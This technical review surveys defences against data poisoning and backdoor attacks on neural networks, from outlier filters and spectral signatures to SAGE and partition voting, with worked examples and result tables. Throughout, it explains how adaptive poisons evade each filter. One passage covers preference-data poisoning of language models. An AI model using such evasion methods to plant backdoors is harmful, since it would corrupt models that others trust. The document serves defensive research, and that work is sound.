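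Steinhardt and colleagues applied the bound to a filter that was given the true class centres and used both a point's distance from its class centre and its distance along the line between centres. With 30% poison, the certified error was at most 7% for the 1s and 7s and 10% for Dogfish, and no attack they tried raised the actual error above 4%. But on the IMDB reviews, an attack with only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter had the true centres. The low errors on the two image tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well the same filter would work on other data.

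### Poisons that move the filter's centre

In practice, a defender does not know the true centres and may have to compute them from data that could itself be poisoned. Enough poisoned samples can then shift the centres that the filter uses to detect them.

For example, a class might have 100 clean samples, each a number between −2.5 and 2.5, with an average of 0. The filter discards everything more than 3 away from the class average. If an attacker adds one poison at 3.9, the average moves to 0.04, and the filter discards the poison. If the attacker adds 30 poisons at 3.9, the average moves to 117/130 = 0.9. The poisons are now exactly 3 away, so the filter keeps them. It also discards any clean samples below −2.1, which moves the average of the remaining data further towards the poisons.

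With two classes and many features, poisoned samples can also rotate the line between the class centres, along which one of the filters measures distance. Steinhardt and colleagues used both effects against a filter that computed its centres from the clean and poisoned data together. With 30% poison, the error rose to 40% for the 1s and 7s and to 22% for Dogfish, far above the 7% and 10% certified for the true centres. The large share of poison disabled the filter here, although Vassilev and colleagues observed that a large share is usually easier to detect than a small one.

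Small amounts of poison cannot do this. In the one-dimensional example, three poisoned samples instead of 30 could lie no further out than 3.09. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets when the poison amounted to 5% or less, even with centres computed from the mixed data.

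## How are backdoor and clean-label poisons found through a trained network?

Outlier filters have difficulty detecting poisoned samples that are ordinary pictures with a small patch, because a 7 with a few altered pixels in one corner still resembles thousands of other digits. But a network that learns the backdoor must label a clean 7 as "7" and a 7 with the patch as "1", so its inner layers have to respond strongly to the patch. Several filters therefore train a network on the suspect data first and then look for poisoned samples in its feature space.

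In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used MNIST with 10% of each class poisoned and sorted the images of each class into two groups. Sorting by the outputs of the network's last hidden layer separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when sorting by raw pixels.

### Spectral signatures

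A group of poisoned samples in one part of feature space increases the variation of the class in that direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, called this trace a spectral signature and used it as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the feature vector $\phi(x_i)$ of every sample.
2. For each class, subtract the average feature vector $\mu$.
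3. Find the direction $v$, of length 1, along which the centred vectors vary most.
4. Give each sample the score $\left((\phi(x_i) - \mu) \cdot v\right)^2$.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned samples.
6. Train a new network on the remaining data.

Suppose a class has four clean samples with features (0, 1), four clean samples with features (0, −1), and two poisoned samples with features (6, 0). The average is (1.2, 0). Centring moves the clean samples to (−1.2, 1) and (−1.2, −1) and the poisoned ones to (4.8, 0). The squared horizontal values add up to 57.6 and the squared vertical values to 8, so $v$ is horizontal. Each clean sample scores 1.44 and each poisoned sample scores 23.04. With a limit of two, the filter removes three samples, two poisoned and one clean.

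If the poisoned samples are at (1, 0) instead, the horizontal total is only 1.6 and $v$ is vertical. The clean samples score 1 and the poisoned ones 0, so the filter removes three clean samples. $v$ becomes horizontal once the poisoned samples are more than $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, from the centre of the clean ones. Just beyond that distance, the poisoned samples score 3.2 and the clean ones 0.2, so in this example the filter removes either all of the poisoned samples or none of them.

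Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let $p$ be the share of poisoned samples in the class and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{p},$$

then some threshold on the score has less than a share $p$ of the clean samples above it and less than a share $p$ of the poisoned samples below it. In the example, $p$ is 0.2 and $\sigma^2$ is 1, so a distance of 5.5 is enough. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the required distance is 11 times $\sigma$, and if 1% is poisoned, it is 24.5 times $\sigma$. The filter can succeed at shorter distances, as it does in the example between 2.24 and 5.5, but without this guarantee.

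In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. The trigger was a single pixel or a small X or L. Before filtering, the attack succeeded against their ResNet between 74% and 99.9% of the time. After filtering and retraining, its success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above the rate at which a cleanly trained network made the same errors. In the worst case, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but these were too few to create a working backdoor. The filter also removed every poisoned image from "pets", a more varied class that combined cats and dogs.

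The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so the algorithm removes samples from every class. With a limit of 500 poisoned images per class, it removes 7,500 CIFAR-10 images, at least 7,000 of which are clean if the attacker poisoned 500.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues also train a network on the suspect data and examine each class separately. They reduce the outputs, or activations, of the last hidden layer to ten numbers per sample. They then divide the class into two clusters with k-means, which makes the squared distances from the samples to their cluster's average as small as it can.

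In the ten-point example, the best division isolates the two poisoned samples when they are at (6, 0). When they are at (1, 0), it puts the upper four clean samples in one cluster and the lower four in the other, together with both poisoned samples. The best division again changes at a distance of 2.24, so both methods fail below the same distance in this example.

K-means produces two clusters even if a class is entirely clean, so the defender has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways:

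- **Retraining.** Train a new network without the cluster and let it classify the samples left out. Divide the number that get their original label by the number that get the most common other label. A result below 1 indicates poison.
- **Size.** Suspect a cluster if it is smaller than the largest share of the class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned.
- **Fit.** Compute the silhouette score, which is high if samples are much closer to their own cluster than to the other. A high score suggests that the class really contains two groups.

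For example, suppose a cluster has 600 images labelled "1", and the new network classifies 12 of them as "1" and 570 as "7". The ratio is 12/570, or about 0.02, so the images are probably altered 7s. In the experiments, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The size test was also clear. Poisoned samples made up 9% to 30% of the affected classes, while the smaller cluster in a clean class held at least 30% of the samples. The silhouette scores overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. Retraining was therefore the most reliable test, but also the slowest.

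The original results were nearly perfect on MNIST and perfect on two other datasets. One had photographs of traffic signs, in which stop signs with a sticker were labeled "speed limit". The other had film reviews, in which positive reviews ending with a made-up signature were labeled "negative". The method also worked when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class. A person could often confirm the result by looking at a cluster, for example by seeing that images labeled "speed limit" showed stop signs.

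The defender can relabel a poisoned cluster with the class that the new network gives it and continue training, instead of discarding the cluster. On an MNIST dataset with 33% poison, the continued training took 14 passes through the relabelled samples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data. The error over clean and poisoned images fell from 31–35%, depending on the digit, to at most 1.6%.

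In most of these tests, poison made up a large share of the target class, from 10% to 33%. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade the method but called for further work.

### Neighbours with a different label

A targeted clean-label attack has no trigger and may use only a few poisoned samples. In the earlier example, 1s were altered to lie close to a chosen 7 in feature space. The altered images keep the label "1", but most of their neighbours in that space are 7s.

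*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this mismatch. For every training sample, Deep k-NN finds the $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the sample if its label is not the most common one among them. The label sanitisation method of Paudice and colleagues uses a similar vote, but it compares samples by their original data rather than their features, and it changes labels instead of removing samples.

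The choice of $k$ matters because poisoned samples around the same victim share a label and count towards one another's majority. Suppose 50 altered 1s surround the chosen 7 and all the other nearby images are 7s. With $k = 60$, each altered image has 49 neighbours labelled "1" and 11 labelled "7", so the filter keeps it. With $k = 101$, it has 49 labelled "1" and 52 labelled "7", so the filter removes it. Peri and colleagues therefore recommend a $k$ of more than twice the number of poisoned samples.

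In tests on CIFAR-10 against 16 sets of 50 poisoned images, Deep k-NN with $k = 5000$ removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones, and none of the attacks succeeded afterwards. A filter that removed the 1% of images furthest from their class centres removed 395 of the poisoned images, and a one-class support vector machine removed 168. Against a second attack, which surrounds the victim with five poisoned images, Deep k-NN again removed nearly all the poisoned images, along with 4.3% of the clean ones.

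In both tests, the features came from a network trained only on clean data. The defender then fine-tuned the existing network, or trained it a little further, on the filtered data. The results therefore provide little evidence about a defender who has only poisoned data and must train a network from scratch.

The vote also fails if the victim's class is too small. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which presents a stronger clean-label attack, reports that poisoned samples usually pass the filter when they outnumber the genuine samples of that class. For example, if 60 altered 1s surround a victim in a dataset with 50 genuine 7s, each altered 1 has 59 neighbours labelled "1", so the 7s cannot outnumber the 1s at any $k$ above 59. The filter is also less effective if the victim belongs to none of the classes in the training data. Even when the filter stopped the *Bullseye Polytope* attack completely,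 it needed a $k$ above 150 and discarded more than 70 samples, 45 of them clean.

### When the features do not separate

All three filters rely on poisoned samples having features that are unusual for their label. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that every backdoor defence requires an assumption about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

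*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures filter on poisoned images whose features were close to those of clean images in the target class. For each of several pairs of classes, the filter flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. Flagging 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images, but for most pairs the filter caught none. This is what one would expect if the poisoned images lay near the centre of the class along the direction of greatest variation, like those at (1, 0) in the worked example.

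Subtle triggers can also make poisons hard to detect without a special attack. Guo and colleagues report that clean and poisoned features do not separate well when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel. But Tran and colleagues had removed single-pixel backdoors from the same dataset, so the trigger alone does not determine whether a filter works.

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that how clearly poisoned and clean samples separate also depends on the amount of poison, the dataset and the network. The two groups were harder to tell apart when 0.1% of the training set was poisoned than when 1% was. For one attack, they separated much more clearly in a standard ResNet with 11.2 million parameters than in a smaller one with 270,000.

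Some attacks deliberately reduce the separation by adding the trigger to some images but keeping their correct labels. The network can then no longer rely on the trigger alone, so the trigger has less influence on the features. Qi and colleagues compared several filters on such attacks and on ordinary ones, using close to the smallest amount of poison that still gave a high attack success rate. The table gives the average share of poisoned samples that each filter caught. SCAn and SPECTRE are later filters that use statistics of clean data to improve the separation, and GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs.

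| Dataset and attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary patch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label backdoor | 58.7% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive patch | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive faint pattern | 51.6% | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| GTSRB, ordinary patch | 98.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 100% |
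| GTSRB, adaptive patch | 64.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.2% |
| GTSRB, adaptive faint pattern | 43.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

SPECTRE caught most of the adaptive poisons on CIFAR-10 but none on GTSRB, so good results on one dataset are weak evidence of good results on another. Spectral signatures did better on GTSRB partly because they removed more images. Against the adaptive patch, for example, they also flagged 25.4% of the clean images.

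Researchers are still trying to improve the older filters. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies spectral signatures for models of program code. Every attack configuration tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned. Small shares of poison are also the hardest case for spectral signatures, according to the condition Tran and colleagues derived.

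### Confusion training

The filters above train a network in the usual way and depend on whatever separation results. Confusion training, which Qi and colleagues proposed as a remedy, changes the training so that the network forgets the true classes but still learns the trigger. The defender needs a small set of clean images in addition to the suspect data, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
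2. Continue training on two batches at once, one from the suspect data with its given labels and one from the clean set with random wrong labels.
3. Choose new wrong labels at every step, so that the network cannot memorise them.
4. Flag every suspect sample for which the network still predicts the given label.

The loss in step 2 is

$$\frac{\text{loss on the suspect batch} + (\lambda - 1) \times \text{loss on the mislabelled clean batch}}{\lambda}.$$

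If $\lambda = 10$, for example, the mislabelled batch counts nine times as much as the suspect one. From the mislabelled batch, the network learns that the shape of a 7 can mean any digit except "7". But none of the clean images has the trigger, so that batch doesn't contradict the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The network might now label a clean 7 in the suspect data as "3", which differs from its given label, so the filter keeps it. The network still labels a 7 with the trigger as "1", which matches the label the attacker gave it, so the filter flags it.

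Qi and colleagues repeat this process several times. After each round, they leave out the samples with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, so the poisoned share of the remaining training data grows. They also try to identify the attacker's target class and flag samples only in that class, which prevents false alarms in the others. The clean images do not need labels because the network from step 1 can label them.

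With 2,000 clean images, confusion training caught at least 94% of the poisoned samples in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 9 on GTSRB, and it flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. Attacks on networks trained on the filtered data succeeded less than 5% of the time in every case. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images and 1% poison, confusion training caught more than 99% of the poisoned images from three ordinary attacks and flagged about 0.1% of the clean ones. Qi and colleagues filtered the ImageNet data with a small network and then trained a much larger one on the filtered data, and the larger network had no working backdoor. The method also caught over 99% of poisoned samples in a malware dataset.

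With only 250 clean images, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose to as much as 21.4%, and the share of adaptive-patch poisons caught fell to 84.3%. Networks trained on the remaining data still had over 91% accuracy and an attack success rate of at most 5.2%. The clean set must be free of the trigger, since an image with the trigger and a random label would weaken the link that the method is meant to preserve. Meta-Sift, a separate method, is meant to pick such a set out of the poisoned data itself.

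Confusion training was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which are harder to train.

An attacker who knows the method could make the trigger's effect depend on the true class, which the network is supposed to forget. Qi and colleagues tried an attack in which the trigger changes each class to the next one, and the detection rate fell to 86.6%. When the trigger was a rotation of the whole image, which adds no artificial pattern, the rate fell to 83.6%. In both cases, filtering still reduced the attack success rate to below 8%. They warn that the method has no proven guarantee and that stronger adaptive attacks may exist. They tested it only on backdoors, and it may not work on targeted clean-label poisons because these share no trigger.

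### Scaling the network's parameters

IBD-PSC, from Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, tests how firmly a network holds to its prediction. They designed it to screen inputs to a trained network, but it can also screen the training data. It uses batch normalisation, an operation found in most modern image networks. For a value $a$ in one layer, this operation computes

$$b = \gamma\, \frac{a - m}{s} + \beta,$$

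where $m$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of such values, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in training. Multiplying $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 makes $b$ 1.5 times as large. If the defender does this in several layers, the network usually becomes less confident in its labels for clean images but remains confident in its labels for images with the trigger.

The defender scales the last layer first, then adds earlier layers one at a time until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small clean set (100 images in the experiments). This gives the first of five scaled networks, and each later network has one more scaled layer than the one before. An image's score is the average confidence that the five networks assign to the original label, and the filter flags the image if the score is above 0.9. For example, it flags an image with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97,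 0.95 and 0.96 (average 0.97) but not one with confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 (average 0.42).

Hou and colleagues offer a partial explanation by proving that, under certain assumptions, making the features large enough causes a backdoored network to assign every input to the attacker's target class. The network's prediction then changes for a clean image from another class, but not for an image with the trigger, which it already assigned to the target class. By the same reasoning, predictions for clean images of the target class would also stay the same and cause false alarms. In tests on individual inputs, the filter flagged 0.2% of these images when the trigger was a patch, but 69.2% when it was a slight warping of the image.

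To clean a training set, the defender trains a network on it and then applies the test to every training image. Hou and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged | Images removed | Attack success after retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 6.6% | 7,985 | 0.5% | 89.3% |
| Slight warping | 100% | 8.1% | 9,119 | 0.2% | 87.8% |
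| Spatial transformation | 100% | 7.9% | 8,536 | 0.9% | 86.0% |

They describe the false positive rate as close to zero, which these figures do not support. Still, two other recent filters did worse. One flagged 13% to 19% of the clean images and caught only 55% of the warped ones, and the other caught 30% of the warped ones.

The accuracy after retraining was 5 to 8 percentage points below the 94.4% that Hou and colleagues report for a network without a backdoor. The loss of clean images probably does not explain the whole difference, because networks in the confusion-training experiments remained over 91% accurate after losing up to a fifth of their clean data. The training settings may also have differed.

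The fixed threshold of 0.9 can also fail when little of the data is poisoned. With 0.5% of the data poisoned by warping, the filter flagged 86% of clean images. Applying it would have removed most of the dataset, even though the attack had a success rate of only 3.9%.

Hou and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls the training and teaches the network to classify clean images correctly even after scaling. The AUROC was at least 0.93 in 11 of 12 such tests and 0.82 in the other. They attribute this to how the defender chooses the layers to scale. The attacker had prepared the network's later layers for scaling, so the defender's procedure scaled earlier layers too, starting with 15 layers instead of 10. An attacker who prepared more layers might be harder to detect.

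## What does removing suspected samples cost, and how much checked data does it need?

A filter can remove every poisoned sample and still ruin the model if it also removes most of the clean data. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) therefore judge cleaning by three results. After the defender retrains on the filtered data, the attack success rate should be low, accuracy on clean data should be close to that of a model trained without poison, and the filter should have discarded few samples.

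### How many clean samples a filter discards

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. A filter that finds 96% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones removes 480 poisoned and 495 clean images, or 975 in total. The table shows the same filter's results for other amounts of poison.

| Poisons among 50,000 images | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Poisoned share of removed images |
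|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,800 | 450 | 91% |
| 500 | 480 | 495 | 49% |
| 50 | 48 | 500 | 9% |
| 5 | About 5 | 500 | 1% |

The filter discards about 500 clean images even when there are only five poisons. Losing 1% of the clean data usually does little harm to accuracy, so a defender may accept this. The loss is a bigger problem if the discarded images come mostly from one small class, or if a person has to examine every flagged image. With only five poisons, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the flagged images to be poisons.

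Published false positive rates are not always comparable, because papers define them differently. Qi and colleagues use the usual definition, the share of clean images that are removed. Han and colleagues instead report the share of removed images that are clean. With 500 poisons, the example filter has a false positive rate of 1% by the usual definition and 51% by Han and colleagues' definition.

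The share of poisons removed also doesn't determine whether the attack still works, because the remaining poisons may be too few to create a backdoor, as in the spectral signatures experiments. Finding out requires retraining the model and measuring the attack success rate, which is possible in an experiment but not in practice, where the defender doesn't know the trigger or the victim.

### Can people check the data?

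Many defences, including confusion training, need a verified set, usually of clean images. The obvious way to get one is to have people inspect the data. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works in *META-SIFT*. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each set. They hired 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies, and three different inspectors examined each set.

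The inspectors missed 8% of the poisons when the attacker had changed only the label, 11% when the attacker had changed both image and label, and over 86% when the attacker had changed only the image. Flagging 100 of the 1,000 images at random would miss about 90% of the poisons. The inspectors also flagged 9.1% of the clean images. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and people may do better with larger ones, which the study did not include.

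A few missed poisons can matter a great deal. Zeng and colleagues put some into the supposedly clean sets that five defences rely on:

| Defence | Measure | With a clean set | Poisons put in | With the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (finds poisoned images) | Poisons caught | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.1% |
| MNTD (finds backdoored networks) | AUROC | 0.999 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.628 |
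| Neural Cleanse (repairs the network) | Attack success rate | 18.8% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU (repairs the network) | Attack success rate | 12.6% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.8% |
| MW-Net (gives suspect labels less weight) | Accuracy | 91.2% | 20 of 100 | 81.8% |

The abstract of *META-SIFT* attributes these failures to less than 1% poison in the set, but only I-BAU's set had that little. MW-Net also held up better than the others, keeping more than half of its advantage over ordinary training (70.0% accuracy) with a fifth of its labels wrong. But a single bad image was enough to make the frequency detector fail. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, 100 images chosen at random have a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

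Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, chooses a clean set from the poisoned data. It looks for the division of the data that gives a network trained on one part the highest loss on the other. Suppose some 7s have a patch and the label "1". A network trained on clean digits will have a high loss on these, so the division with the highest loss should put clean digits in the training part and the poisons in the other. Trying every division is impossible, so Meta-Sift trains a small network that gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1. It repeats this five times on randomly altered copies of the images and keeps the samples with the highest average weights.

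On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected contained no poisons in any of 12 attacks. Five older ways of ranking the images were often no better than random selection. The frequency detector caught 88.5% of patch poisons when it used Meta-Sift's images as its reference, 89.3% with a truly clean set, and 44.9% with a random set. The attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the target class in these tests, so they provide little evidence about rarer poisons.

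### SAGE: a vote among 22 verified images

Anyone who checks images carefully enough to confirm that some are clean will probably find some poisons too. Most defences discard the poisons, but Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses them. Its standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

A classifier trained on 22 images would simply memorise them. SAGE therefore trains nothing on the verified set and takes a weighted vote instead. Let $g_j$ be 1 if verified image $j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of images $i$ and $j$, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score of image $i$ is

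$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

and SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. The constant $\tau$ determines how much more a similar image counts than a dissimilar one.

Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and an image is equally similar to all 20 clean examples. If its similarity to each of the two poisons is 0.3 higher, each poison counts $e^{3.9}$, or about 49, times as much as a clean example. The score is then 98.8/118.8 = 0.83, and SAGE removes the image. If the similarity is only 0.1 higher, the score is 0.27 and SAGE keeps the image. The poisons outweigh the clean examples only if their similarity to the image is higher by at least $\ln(10)/13$, or about 0.18. This margin depends on $\tau$, and *SAGE* lists values of about 13 and 3.5 for what appears to be the same design. With 3.5, the margin would be 0.66.

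The feature vectors come from a network that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, which has no images in common with the datasets under attack. They trained it with the same voting rule that SAGE later uses:

1. Draw four groups of 200 images, with two images from each of the 100 classes in every group.
2. Treat the labels of one group as known, and predict the labels of the other three by a similarity-weighted vote.
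3. Adjust the network and $\tau$ to reduce the prediction error.
4. Repeat until each group has served as the known one, then draw new groups.

An image gets the right label only if images of its own class are close to it, so the network learns to place similar images together. Training takes about 30 minutes, and screening 50,000 images takes four minutes.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE against seven clean-label attacks. Three are targeted. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope place the poisons near the victim in feature space. Gradient matching alters the poisons so that training on them pushes the network toward mislabeling the victim. The other four attacks are backdoors. Narcissus computes its trigger using public images, and three versions of Wicked Oddities use known triggers but choose which images to poison for the greatest effect.

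The targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 used 500 poisons and three perturbation budgets, with 20 trials per setting. SAGE found between 480 and 500 poisons on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total, so it performed similarly to the filter in the worked example. After the removal, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded in at most one trial in 20. The table compares the defences against gradient matching at the middle budget. During training, EPIC drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest.

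| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy | Images removed | Poisons among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94.9% | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 5% | 89.9% | 897 | 480 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 90.1% | 225 | 39 |
| EPIC | 5% | 87.9% | 20,174 | 60 |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 89.5% | 1,000 | 51 |

EPIC stopped the attack as often as SAGE did but discarded 40% of the dataset. Meta-Sift was built to keep the images it ranks highest, but Han and colleagues tested it by discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest.

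Deep k-NN's removal of 225 of 50,000 images should not have lowered accuracy by almost five points, so the undefended and filtered networks probably differed in some other way, perhaps in their training. Deep k-NN also left 461 poisons in place, yet the attack nearly always failed. Some of the drop in attack success, including SAGE's, may therefore have nothing to do with the filters. The number of trials is also small, and an attack that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%.

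On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, Han and colleagues tested only one attack, Bullseye Polytope, with 250 poisons. SAGE removed 187 images, 126 of them poisons, and accuracy rose from 61.5% to 61.7%. The attack's successes fell from six of 20 trials (30%) to two (10%), which could easily be due to chance.

In the backdoor attacks, the attacker poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class. The table shows how often the retrained network assigned images with the trigger to the attacker's class. FLARE is a recent filter that checks all hidden layers for unusual activations.

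| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Wicked, patch trigger | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Wicked, blended trigger | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 56.8% | 10.2% |
| Wicked, wave-pattern trigger | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

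FLARE had the lowest attack success rates against the Wicked attacks, but its networks were only 46% to 55% accurate, compared with 93% to 95% for SAGE. The problem remains unsolved in all six columns, since a backdoor that works on 46% of images is still a threat. *SAGE* omits removal counts, one of its three measures, for these attacks.

### How many verified poisons are enough?

Against the three targeted attacks at the smallest budget, two verified poisons were enough to find most of the others, provided the clean examples covered all ten classes evenly. When Han and colleagues chose the clean examples at random, SAGE needed about five. Random choice also raised the number of clean images removed from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200, probably because images from a class without clean examples had nothing similar to vote for them. (The figure of 200 is itself doubtful, since the main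 results imply 347 to 506 clean images removed at that budget.)

Finding even two poisons can require checking many images. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a perfect inspector who checks images in random order needs to look at about 200 on average to find two. If only five are poisoned, the average is about 16,700. Real inspectors miss most poisons of this kind. SAGE therefore suits a defender who already has some confirmed poisons, for instance from investigating an earlier incident, better than one who only suspects an attack.

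Han and colleagues assume that every label in the verified set is correct and did not test what happens if a poisoned sample is among the clean examples. They also expect SAGE to do worse on images unlike those in CIFAR-100, such as medical scans.

Han and colleagues also did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker could make the poisons differ from one another, so that the verified ones no longer resemble the rest, though each poison might then be less effective. They argue that an attacker who lacks the feature network cannot compute the similarities. This may offer little protection, because CIFAR-100 is public and anyone can train a similar network. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on copies of detectors worked nearly as well as attacks on the originals.

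### Voting instead of removing

A defender can also keep all the data and limit how much any one sample can affect the classifier's predictions. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into $k$ parts, train a separate network on each, and combine the networks' predictions by vote. They assign each sample to a part using a fixed function of its own content, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding or deleting a sample changes only one part, one network and at most one vote.

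This leads directly to a guarantee. If $n_c$ networks vote for the winning class $c$, the result cannot change unless the attacker adds or deletes more than

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{I}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

samples. The term $\mathbb{I}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class has the lower number and 0 otherwise, because the lower number wins a tie. For example, if 32 of 50 networks vote "7" and 12 vote "1", the formula gives (32 − 13)/2, rounded down to 9. Nine changed votes leave "7" ahead by 23 to 21, and a tenth produces a tie that "1" wins.

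The guarantee holds for any attack, and it requires neither checked data nor discarding samples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool networks trained on clean data.

Splitting the training data into parts lowers accuracy because each network trains on only a fraction of the data. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, at least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against nine insertions or deletions, but overall accuracy was 70.2%. The same type of network, Network in Network, was 88.5% accurate in the 2015 DeepFool experiments. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the median guarantee fell to five samples. On MNIST, which is much easier, accuracy was 95.9% with 1,200 parts, and the median guarantee was 448 samples.

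Replacing an image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so a guarantee against nine insertions or deletions covers only four altered images, while the attacks on SAGE altered 500. If the attacker can change only labels, each network can learn from all the images but use only the labels in its own part of the data. With this version, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flipped labels at 89.0% accuracy, but it does not protect against altered images.

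Training many networks does not have to take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi trained narrower networks on parts of an ImageNet dataset whose images were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single full-sized network. Classifying 50,000 images was slower, however, taking 119 seconds with the 16 networks and 15 seconds with the single one.

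Later work has tried to strengthen the guarantee that voting provides. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) does this by using each sample in several networks. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the networks to certify them against wrong labels. Such gains may be limited. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if each network learns as efficiently as possible from its data, but this depends on an unproven conjecture.

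Voting can also work well where the guarantee no longer applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested 20 language models that vote on each word or word fragment. The attacker manipulated 10% of the data that teach the models which answers people prefer, trying to make them mention a chosen name or topic. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% against the 20 voting together.

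### Tiny shares of enormous datasets

In most of these experiments, poisons made up at least about 1% of the data. For datasets collected from the web, 1% may be far more than an attacker needs. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. In LAION-400M, the smaller of the two, that is 40,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets. In earlier experiments, poisoning as little as 0.001% of the data was enough to plant backdoors or targeted errors.

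The example filter has a false positive rate of 1%, so it would remove about four million clean images from LAION-400M along with 38,400 of the 40,000 poisons.

These datasets are lists of web addresses, so an image can change after it is listed and before someone downloads it. Dataset maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from its contents, so that downloaders can reject any file that doesn't match. This defence needs no poison detector, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted it after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The check rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing, and it doesn't help if an image was already poisoned when it was listed.

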